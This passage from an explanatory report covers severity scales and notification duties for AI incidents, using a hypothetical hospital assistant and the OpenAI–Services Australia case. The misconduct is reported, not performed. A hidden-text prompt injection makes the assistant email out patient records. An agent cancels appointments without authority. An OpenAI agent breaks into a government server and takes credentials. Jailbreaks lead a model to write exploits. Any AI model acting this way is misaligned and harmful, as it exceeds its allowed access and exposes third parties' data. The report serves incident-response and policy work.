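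The record gives no reason for either choice. One plausible explanation is that the scorers disagreed about where Copilot ends. The damage stayed within one system if the mail and files Copilot reads are part of that system, but it crossed a boundary if they are separate systems. The hospital would face the same question about the assistant and the patient database. Version 4.0 of CVSS replaces the scope question with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems, so scorers must at least record which systems they think were affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the version 4.0 score as pending.

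These ratings don't measure how likely exploitation is. Security teams often estimate that with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability with a CVE number in the next 30 days. A later Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, has the same CVSS answers as EchoLeak, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists its EPSS probability as 0.5%. GCVE lists 7.2% for EchoLeak, about fourteen times as much. Both figures are of little use for judging the danger to customers, because Microsoft had already issued fixes and Copilot runs on Microsoft's machines, where outsiders would hardly see an attack.

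### Cases CVSS fits badly

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write racist abuse gives the user no access to anything, so the three impact answers are all None and the CVSS formula returns 0.0 whatever the other answers are. Barlow (2026) points out in *Beyond CVSS*, a post for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, that the harm depends on the setting, since hateful text that a model writes to market a children's book affects a company's brand very differently from the same text on an internal page. CVSS version 4.0 has a Safety metric, but it covers physical injury from exploiting a technical vulnerability. Intigriti sells custom severity tables, so it has an interest in this argument, but the 0.0 score follows from the formula itself.

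Suppose one in a thousand of the assistant's answers tells a patient to keep taking a medicine he should stop before surgery. There is no attacker, so CVSS again has nothing to score. But at 300 answers a day, the hospital can expect about 110 such answers a year, and an engineer would need 2,995 test questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Even when there is an attacker, CVSS has no metric for success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be Low or High. Changing EchoLeak's from Low to High would reduce its score from 9.3 to 7.5, whether the attack worked one time in five or one time in a thousand. The tianpan.co blog post *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* argues for rating such flaws by their success rate, which seems right, but it misapplies the rate in its example. It calculates that an injection with an 8% success rate, in an agent that makes a million tool calls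 a day, would cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers daily. That would be true only if someone had planted a hostile instruction in every one of those calls. The success rate of an attack should be multiplied by the number of attempts the attacker can make, and the rate of a spontaneous error by the ordinary volume of use.

Severity scoring assumes an attacker, so it fits poorly when an agent exceeds its authority by accident. For example, a manager asks the assistant to tidy up tomorrow's double bookings, and it cancels twelve patients' appointments without asking anyone. To score this, the rater has to treat someone as the attacker. If that is the manager, who has an account, a high integrity impact with no other damage gives 6.5, or Medium. If an ordinary email from a patient had set off the same cancellations, no account would be needed and the score would be 7.5, or High. The difference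 makes sense for an attack, because more people could carry it out without an account, but it is meaningless for an accident, since the twelve patients lose the same appointments either way.

### What might replace or supplement it

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for *agents*, AI systems that take actions through tools. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March. It starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for how much power the agent has. Assessors give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The formulas are:

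Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1.00 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the hospital's flaw has a CVSS version 4.0 score of 8.0. An assessor might give the assistant 1 each for autonomy, natural language and unpredictability, 0.5 each for tools, context and opacity, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 4.5. The uplift is 2 × 0.45 × 1.00 = 0.9, and with weak defences the result is 8.9, or High. Another assessor might give 1 for tools because the assistant has access to mail and patient records, and the result would be 9.0, or Critical. With strong defences, the first assessor's 8.9 becomes 6.0, two points below the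 CVSS score that OWASP describes as the floor.

A bigger problem is that the ten characteristics describe the agent, not the flaw. If an assessor gives both a rude reply and a dangerous medical answer a CVSS score of 0, both get an AIVSS score of 4.4 in this assistant. AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to repair. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends reducing the agent's autonomy and tools before working on the underlying flaw. OWASP calls its mitigation values provisional and warns against averaging scores or comparing decimals within a severity band.

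SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) replaces the numeric score with a short series of questions that lead to an action, such as "repair now" or "repair at the next upgrade". The approach gained influence on 10 June 2026, when CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to US federal agencies. The directive bases repair times on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. Agencies have three days to repair flaws with the most dangerous combinations and must also check for intruders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, and they no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory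 by 7 December.

CISA's answers for EchoLeak were that there was no known exploitation, that attackers could automate the attack and that the technical impact was total. Judging impact is no easier here than in CVSS. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which tracks changes to the record, shows that CISA rated the impact "partial" on 11 June 2025 and had changed its answer by 14 June. CISA publishes these answers only for flaws with a CVE identifier, which leaves out most jailbreaks. The directive is also about repairing systems, whereas the user of a hosted assistant has nothing to patch. The hospital can still use the questions to decide whether to switch something off. OWASP is drafting SSVC decision trees for AI agents.

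Google ranks AI flaws by what it pays for them. Its AI reward programme has eight categories, two for security (S1 and S2) and six for abuse (A1 to A6). TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the most serious, S1, as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". According to SecurityWeek, the top reward at launch for such an attack was $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. For theft of sensitive data, it was $15,000 in both and $10,000 in Google's remaining products. The programme sensibly ranks altering someone's data above reading it. But the reward also depends on how much the product matters to Google, even though a victim whose mail leaks through a minor product loses just as much. Because the programme only sets rewards, it also gives suppliers no way to rate an incident.

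The fourth proposal covers only jailbreaks and grew out of a dispute over severity. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that Anthropic's own tests then showed that several weaker models could do the same. The government and Anthropic had no shared way to express whether that made the jailbreak serious. The next month Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners on the scale.

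Assessors rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is immediately rated CJS-0. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating therefore reflects whether the world has become more dangerous, which is what a government wants to know. But a jailbreak's rating can also fall because a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards, even though the jailbroken model has not changed.

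Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the OWASP project, argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer to merge it with OWASP's. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity itself. The objection about ownership is fair, but OWASP's scale could not replace the companies' scale in its current form because it doesn't measure what a jailbreak gives an attacker.

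### An incident scale for supplier and customer

All four proposals rate flaws, techniques or reports, but at 8:40 on Tuesday the hospital and the software company need a scale for the incident. The scale has to work before anyone understands the cause, so each level should depend on something that a clerk or an engineer on duty can observe. The hospital and the company could put the following scale in their contract.

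| Level | Observable trigger | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The assistant attempted something it should not do, and a control stopped it before it had any effect | The mail server blocks the message with the 43 records |
| 3 | The assistant broke a rule, and the effects stayed inside the customer's organisation | A clerk is shown records she has no right to see |
| 2 | Data reached an outsider, or the assistant's action affected someone outside the organisation, and the assistant can no longer repeat it | The records have left, and the hospital has cut off the assistant's mailbox |
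| 1 | As at level 2, but the assistant can still repeat it; or somebody is physically hurt; or a second customer reports the same thing | 8:40 on Tuesday, with the assistant still answering mail |

The hospital's incident starts at level 1 and drops to level 2 when the staff withdraw the assistant's access. If the software company then finds the same white text in another hospital's mail, the incident returns to level 1. The record should keep the highest level reached, so that quick containment doesn't make the leak look minor afterwards. These levels set the pace of work between the two companies. A separate legal test determines whether the event is a "serious incident".

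Either party should be able to raise the level immediately by phoning the other and naming the trigger it has observed. Lowering it should require both parties' agreement and a piece of evidence, such as a mail log showing no further messages to outside addresses. Anthropic's draft similarly lets assessors raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one but not lower it. Both rules reflect the fact that early information about an incident is usually incomplete, and the missing part is more often bad news. The laboratory has no contract with the hospital, so it would raise the level through the software company, which should have to pass the change on at once. Patients cannot set a level, but they can report a trigger, for example by phoning to say that a stranger knows their diagnosis.

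### Whose rating should govern

Suppliers have good reasons for wanting the final say on severity. They see reports from every customer, they know how the product works, and if 200 hospitals can each rate their own problem critical, the rating no longer separates urgent problems from others. But a supplier doesn't know what each customer has connected to the product or what its staff do with it. Suppose a software company rates a flaw Important because a clerk must click "send" before any data leave. The hospital knows that its clerks click "send" 300 times a day and no longer read what they are sending, so the click doesn't protect it and the flaw is as bad as one that needs no click. A supplier may also have a financial reason to prefer the lower rating if the contract ties compensation or repair times to it.

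Under CISA's directive *Bod 26-04*, CISA answers the questions about exploitation, automation and technical impact for every CVE identifier, and each agency answers the question about its own exposure. Suppliers and customers could divide the work in the same way. The supplier would rate the flaw in the product and use that rating to order its own queue. The customer would rate what the flaw or incident means in its organisation, and use that rating to decide everything it controls, including whether to switch the assistant off. A hospital, for example, should be free to switch off a system even if the supplier rated the flaw "Moderate".

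When the supplier and the customer rate an incident differently, the higher rating should determine how the supplier's engineers respond until the party with the lower rating produces evidence against it. This also protects customers that underestimate an incident. If the hospital dismisses an incident involving 43 records but the software company has seen the same email at eleven other customers, the software company's rating should prevail and the company should call the hospital. Customers will sometimes overstate severity, and engineers will lose some nights to false alarms. Requiring an observable trigger limits this, because a client's importance does not count as one. Google's Project Zero team holds that severity should have no effect on when a finder publishes a vulnerability.

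Customers also have to adjust severity ratings to their own circumstances. CVSS has always let organisations do this, but Resilient Cyber notes that most never do. When it buys the assistant, the hospital needs to write down which records the assistant can open, whom it can write to and which of its actions a person really checks, because it will not work out its exposure when a problem arises. Federal agencies now face a similar task. Directive 26-04 does not bind their contractors, but CISA has told the agencies to review the contracts of those who run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

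## When and how a supplier tells its customers

The hospital found out before its supplier did because a clerk happened to read the sent mail. A supplier is often better placed to notice an incident, since it can search all its customers' records at once. Suppose that on Tuesday morning the software company searches its logs for the address that received the 43 records. It finds that its assistant also wrote to that address at 00:31, from an account that three hospitals in a regional group share, and that nobody in the group has noticed.

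The software company now owes the group a *notification*, a private message in which a supplier tells a particular party that an incident has affected it or may have done so. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, deals with a flaw and ends in publication. Reports to regulators have their own legal deadlines.

### What starts the clock

A promise to notify customers "within 48 hours" is ambiguous unless both sides agree on when the 48 hours start. They could start when the supplier first suspects an incident, when it confirms one, or when it knows whom the incident affected.

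| Starting point | In the example | A 48-hour limit ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicion | Tuesday, 10:15: the search finds the outside address in the group's account | Thursday, 10:15 |
| Confirmation | Tuesday, 16:30: an engineer opens the message and sees patient records | Thursday, 16:30 |
| Identification | Thursday, 9:00: the company works out which of the three hospitals treats these patients | Saturday, 9:00 |

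The company could therefore notify its customers on Thursday morning or on Saturday and keep the same promise. Starting the clock at confirmation or identification also rewards slow investigation with a later deadline.

Starting at suspicion is difficult because engineers often have vague suspicions. As they did for severity, the parties can name something observable, such as a log entry, an alert or a complaint that points to a particular customer. The search result at 10:15 qualifies. The company has no reason to wait until it knows which of the three hospitals is involved, because it can warn all three.

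The contract should also specify whose knowledge starts the notification period. If the period starts only when the legal department learns of a leak, an engineer can know about it for a week before the period begins.

### Waiting for the facts, or sending what there is

Suppliers who prefer to wait have a reasonable argument. Most early signs of trouble are false alarms, and the outside address might belong to a family doctor. A false alarm makes work for the customer's staff, who go back to answering mail by hand and may phone patients who were never at risk. A wrong statement is hard to take back, and customers who receive many of them stop reading. The supplier will also soon know more, so a short delay does little damage.

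The last premise matters most, and the customer has no control over it. If the engineer opens the message that afternoon, they lose six hours, but if she opens it in three weeks, the other premises no longer justify the wait.

One reason to send an early, partial notice is that the customer can do things the supplier can't. The group can take the assistant out of its mailbox, check its own patient records for other odd activity and prepare to warn patients. These steps help less the longer the assistant keeps answering mail. The group also knows things the supplier doesn't. Someone at its appointment desk may recognise the outside address in a minute, so telling the customer is often the quickest way to find out whether the alarm is false. This answers much of the worry that an early notice may be inaccurate, provided the supplier makes clear what it knows and what it only suspects.

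A little arithmetic shows where the two sides really differ. Let *q* be the chance that the suspicion is right, *C* the cost to the customer of a false alarm, and *D* the damage that a notice now would prevent, compared with a notice after confirmation. Telling the customer now is worthwhile when

q × D > (1 − q) × C.

If one suspicion in ten is right and a false alarm costs the group €3,000 in staff time, an early notice is worthwhile when it would prevent more than €27,000 of damage (0.9 × 3,000 ÷ 0.1). If half of such suspicions are right, the threshold is €3,000. The damage an early notice would prevent is small when the supplier confirms within hours and can itself stop the assistant, and it grows with each day that confirmation takes. It can therefore be sensible to wait an afternoon for confirmation, but almost never a month.

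### OpenAI and Services Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server without an account or password.

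IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, reports that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The model also wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

On 23 November 2026 the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on these documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Accounts that put the break-in on 18 June, such as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), are consistent with American time.

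| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the statistics portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in its "daily sweep" of that inbox |
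| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the vulnerability is real; its head gives other technology executives "an initial heads-up" |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence body |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email |
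| 22 September | The agency contacts OpenAI for details for the first time, and officials hold a technical briefing with the company |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

The dates when Services Australia told the Signals Directorate and first had contact with OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

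The news of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the incident. It found the break-in only when it reviewed its logs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A notice clause could not have shortened that period. Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. Albanese objected to the company's delay and to how it delivered the news. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

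OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company took 29 days to contact those affected because it wanted to establish more of the facts first, Information Age reported. But he said the lesson was that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had already conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for both the break-in and its response.

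Kwon's explanation is the usual argument for waiting, but in this case the wait did not produce an accurate notice. In the email, OpenAI reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Its statement of 28 September, less than three weeks later, included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. After a four-week investigation, the notice had left out a fact that any security team would want on the first day, because stolen credentials may open other systems until somebody changes them.

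Meanwhile, the vulnerability stayed open to anyone else who might find it. Only the agency could close the portal, and it did so after hearing about the breach. The harm turned out to be small. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. But OpenAI could not have known in August whether someone else had found the same vulnerability, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that without the email, Services Australia might never have discovered the breach.

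Early statements do change, as the advocates of waiting predict. In Information Age's first report, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles described the agents' contact with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", with only public information involved. Four days later OpenAI reported that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had tried and failed to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. The remedy is to mark early statements as provisional. Marles had no better information to give on 24 September, and the public was entitled to hear something that day.

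### The wrong inbox

OpenAI's choice of address is partly defensible, because Services Australia publishes it for people who have found a weakness in its systems, and part of what OpenAI had to report was a weakness. In *Report a cyber security system risk*, the agency promises to acknowledge such reports within five business days and to reply within 21 business days if it confirms the risk. It directs reports of cyber-attacks to the Signals Directorate instead.

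The agency's staff did well against that timetable. They opened the email on the next business day and confirmed the vulnerability two business days later. But OpenAI also had an incident to report, one that its own agent had caused, and it had written to the agency about a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher might. Staff who receive such an email check whether the vulnerability is real, whereas staff who learn of a break-in ask what the intruder took and whether it is still inside, and they wake colleagues. The agency began by testing the flaw, and it did not take up the email's offer of a briefing and supporting evidence until 22 September.

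*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) contrasts using the public mailbox with contacting the government directly. A phone call to the Signals Directorate on 10 September, five days before Services Australia passed on the news, would probably have saved most of the nine days. Kwon accepted this too, telling the inquiry that the company should use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government know at once.

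### Affected parties without a contract

Services Australia was an affected third party, so it had no contract that could set a deadline, name a contact or give it a right to evidence. It can't easily demand these things afterwards either. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency acknowledges in its plans for breaches at other organisations that it has no legal power to compel them to share information, even when the breach involves credentials that the agency issued. The 43 patients are in an even weaker position because they don't know that the software company exists.

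Much of the Australian experience also applies to customers. They too depend on the supplier to tell them about incidents that leave no trace on their side, and a message sent to the wrong inbox will cause days of delay. But a customer can agree in writing beforehand when and where the supplier will send notices. Other organisations have no such contract, so the supplier has to use at least two routes, such as the affected organisation's security staff and the national cyber-security authority, and telephone until a person answers. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended.

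The Australian government has accepted a review that asks officials to consider time limits for reporting incidents, but the review creates no duty by itself, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### OpenAI as supplier and customer at once

OpenAI behaved differently a few months earlier, when a fault in its own records affected its customers. In February 2026, entries went missing from the audit logs that OpenAI keeps for customers, which record who did what in an organisation's account. OpenAI (2026) describes the repair on its status page. Engineers deployed a fix on 19 February. The next day they asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, for database records that might let them rebuild the missing entries, and learnt that Azure had no detailed ones. On 22 February OpenAI started to restore what it could from other sources. It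 warned that the recovery would be partial and promised to notify affected customers.

Here OpenAI was in the same position as the software company in the hospital example, with both a supplier and customers of its own. It admitted that it could not restore everything instead of waiting until it could. The comparison slightly favors OpenAI, since lost log entries embarrass a company much less than a break-in at a government agency. A status page reaches only the people who look at it, so the individual notices mattered more to those who had lost data.

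### What contracts promise

A supplier and a customer usually put notice terms in a *data processing agreement*, the contract that governs how the supplier handles personal data for the customer. Many of these agreements promise notice "without undue delay", a phrase used in European data-protection law, but set no limit in hours. This wording favors the supplier because it leaves room to dispute whether a notice was late.

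Tucker Ellis' *The AI Vendor Contract Is Becoming More Important Than the Privacy Policy* (2026), an American law firm's advice to companies that buy AI, recommends that suppliers notify customers within a fixed period, ideally 24 to 48 hours after discovering an incident. It also recommends that suppliers preserve the evidence, cooperate in the investigation and help customers with any reports to regulators. The firm negotiates for buyers, so it can be expected to ask for a short period. Still, nothing in the Australian case suggests that 48 hours would have been too short for a first, partial notice, since OpenAI had recorded the incident four weeks before it sent one.

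Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that his company gives notice "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and follows up with regular updates.

| Source | What starts the clock | How soon | Who hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
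| Tucker Ellis, advice to buyers | Discovery of a breach or security incident | Ideally 24 to 48 hours | The customer |
| OpenAI, to the inquiry | A breach by its agents | Immediately, then regular updates | The parties concerned |
| Anthropic, to the inquiry | Detection of AI activity that nobody intended | "within a matter of days, or sooner" | Australian authorities |

The two companies were speaking to politicians about agents that had strayed, and customers cannot enforce what they said. The lawyers' version uses "discovery", which could mean suspicion or confirmation. The hospital's contract should state the trigger in full, such as "24 hours after any employee of the supplier sees a log entry, alert or complaint suggesting that an incident has affected this customer". It should name a hospital contact who answers the phone at night, and a deputy. It should also state that a notice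 is not an admission of fault, since fear of liability gives a supplier's lawyers a reason to delay a notice while they revise it.

### A first notice, written out

The software company sends its first message to the hospital group at 10:50 on Tuesday, 35 minutes after the search, and phones at the same time. The message could read as follows.

> Subject: INCIDENT 0417. Patient records may have left your hospitals. Please call us now.
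>
> At 00:31 today our appointment assistant sent a message from your account to an address outside your group. Last night the same address received patient records from another customer of ours. We know the time, the mailbox and the outside address. We suspect that the message contains patient records, but nobody here has opened it yet. We do not know how many patients this concerns, or which of your three hospitals treats them. We have not yet searched for messages to other unknown addresses. At 10:40 we stopped the assistant from sending mail on your account. It can still read your mailbox and your patient records, and we advise you to withdraw that access now. Please keep all mail that has arrived since Monday noon, including deleted mail. When you call, we will read you the outside address. Please tell us whether anyone recognises it. We will write again by 17:00 today, even if we have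 learnt nothing new. We have told the laboratory that supplies our model. We will not publish anything about this without telling you first. Your contact is our duty manager, who answers this number day and night.

The subject line mentions the incident first so that whoever opens the message treats it as an incident. The word "vulnerability" does not appear, although the incident clearly involves a vulnerability.

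"No evidence of" something can mean that engineers looked carefully and found nothing, or that they have not looked. In the second case, suppliers are most tempted to leave out the sentence "We have not yet searched." OpenAI's remark about credentials would have misled readers less if the company had said which records it had examined.

The message contains no patient names and no copy of the hidden instruction, because people forward notices to colleagues, lawyers and insurers, and an assistant may still be reading the group's mailbox. The company also withholds the outside address, because the group's IT staff might block it before anyone has checked what else was sent there. This last choice is debatable, and a company that cannot reach anyone by telephone within the hour should send the address anyway.

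The promise about publication matters because a hospital that first reads about its own leak in a newspaper has no time to prepare answers for its patients. In the tabled messages, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to announce it themselves.

### Later messages, and passing them on

A supplier that sends partial information takes on a duty to complete it. In the example the company sends four more messages that week.

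| When | What the company tells the group |
| --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 17:00 | The message contained the records of 61 patients. Correction: the assistant wrote to the outside address twice, at 00:31 and at 00:47, and the first notice mentioned only one message |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The laboratory has found that a change on Sunday weakened its filter for invisible text. Its notice follows in full |
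| Thursday, 9:00 | All 61 people are patients of one hospital. The company has searched everything the assistant has sent from the group's account since Sunday and found no messages to unknown addresses beyond the two already reported |
| Friday, 16:00 | The assistant can now reply only to patients' own addresses. The group can decide whether to switch it back on |

The company makes Tuesday's correction openly and refers to the earlier mistake, because a reader who has already briefed the hospital's board needs to know which statement to withdraw. If the company has nothing new to report at 17:00, it still writes and says when it will send the next message. Otherwise the group cannot tell whether the investigation is continuing or has been forgotten.

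The software company could not have written the Wednesday message alone, because only the laboratory knew about its filter. The laboratory cannot tell which hospitals its change affected, but it can notify every customer that used the altered filter between Sunday and Wednesday. Each of those customers then has to work out who its own requests were for.

Deadlines add up along such a chain. If the laboratory has 48 hours to tell the software company, and the software company has 48 hours to tell the hospitals, a hospital may wait 96 hours even if everyone meets their deadline. With a cloud platform in between on the same deadline, it may wait 144. A contract can prevent this by giving the middle supplier much less time, perhaps four hours, to pass on notices from its own supplier, because it doesn't need to investigate anything before forwarding a message. In the example, the laboratory writes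 at 11:00 on Wednesday and the hospitals have the text by 14:00.

The software company should forward the laboratory's notice unaltered, with its own comments underneath. Writing a summary takes time, and the company has an interest in how it reads. For instance, if it blames the laboratory's filter, it may play down the fact that its own program sent the records without checking the recipient. The software company also needs the laboratory's permission to pass the notice on, because confidentiality clauses in their contract may forbid it. It should get that permission when it signs with the laboratory, before any hospital buys the assistant.

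## Legal deadlines for reporting to authorities

The software company's notices to its customers don't replace legally required reports to public authorities, and no contract can extend the deadlines for those reports. The authority and the deadline depend on whether the event involves personal data, an insecure product, a high-risk use of AI or a very large model. One leak can involve several of these, and then different companies have to file different reports.

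The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | The organisation responsible for the data, to the data-protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | In force |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | A company handling data for that organisation, to the organisation | Awareness of a personal data breach | "Without undue delay" | In force |
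| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer, to a national security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to the national market surveillance authority | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
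| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it, to the AI Office | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force |
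| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | From 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | AI companies | Misaligned behaviour or a cyber incident | Not yet set | Bill planned for 2027 |

### Personal data, and when a customer is "aware"

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, calls the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data the *controller*, and a company that handles the data on its behalf a *processor*. The hospital is a controller, the software company is its processor, and the laboratory is a processor one step further down. A *personal data breach* is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The controller must report a breach to its data-protection authority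 within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay (Article 34).

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, says in its breach notification guidelines that a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly before then, but not to delay becoming aware. The clerk could see the 43 records when she opened the sent message at 8:40 on Tuesday, so the hospital would be unwise to count the deadline from any later moment, such as when she told her manager.

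The other hospital group learnt of its leak from the software company. Under the guidelines, such a controller normally becomes aware when its processor informs it. Under a stricter 2017 draft by the board's predecessor, the controller counted as aware as soon as the processor was. That would have given customers a strong reason to demand fast notice in their contracts, but it would also have put hospitals in breach of the law over facts they had no way of knowing. The final rule is fairer to customers, but it lets a slow processor delay the report to the authority without making the controller late. The processor is bound only by a vague duty to tell the controller "without undue delay".

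The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and to require reports only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. The proposal is part of a separate package on data and cybersecurity, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) expects no agreement on it before the first half of 2027.

### Insecure products, and whether a hosted assistant is one

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Most of them apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift to mandatory reporting, because companies had previously shared information about vulnerabilities mostly by choice.

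A manufacturer must report any *actively exploited vulnerability*, which is one that a malicious actor has reliably been shown to have used. It must also report any *severe incident*, which includes an event that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data. According to TechTarget, manufacturers don't have to report routine bugs or vulnerabilities patched before anyone exploited them. The final deadline is 14 days after a corrective measure is available for an exploited vulnerability and a month for a severe incident, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

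The Commission's guidance of July 2026 defines awareness much as the data-protection guidelines do. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) warns that a customer's complaint or a newspaper article can start the reporting period, as an internal alarm can. A misdirected complaint that nobody reads is therefore a legal risk for the supplier.

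Whether the Act applies to a hosted AI service depends on what the customer installs. The Act covers "products with digital elements" and any remote processing that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. On that wording, a model that customers reach only through an API is a service and is not covered. A chatbot in a web browser is usually not covered either. A coding assistant installed on a laptop is a product, and the Act also covers the servers its maker built to run it. If the assistant calls another company's general-purpose model, that alone does not make the model's developer a manufacturer, but the assistant's maker still has to report an exploited vulnerability in its own product.

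The hospital's assistant runs on the software company's machines, so it is probably outside the Act. If the company had also supplied a small plug-in for the hospital's mail program, the same email and 43 records could have required a report within 24 hours. This difference is hard to justify by risk, since a stranger can abuse both versions equally easily. The EU regulates cloud services through another law, the NIS2 directive, which sets its own 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines for "significant" incidents. Member states apply it through national laws, so the hospital and the software company would have to check the Dutch one.

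### High-risk systems under the AI Act

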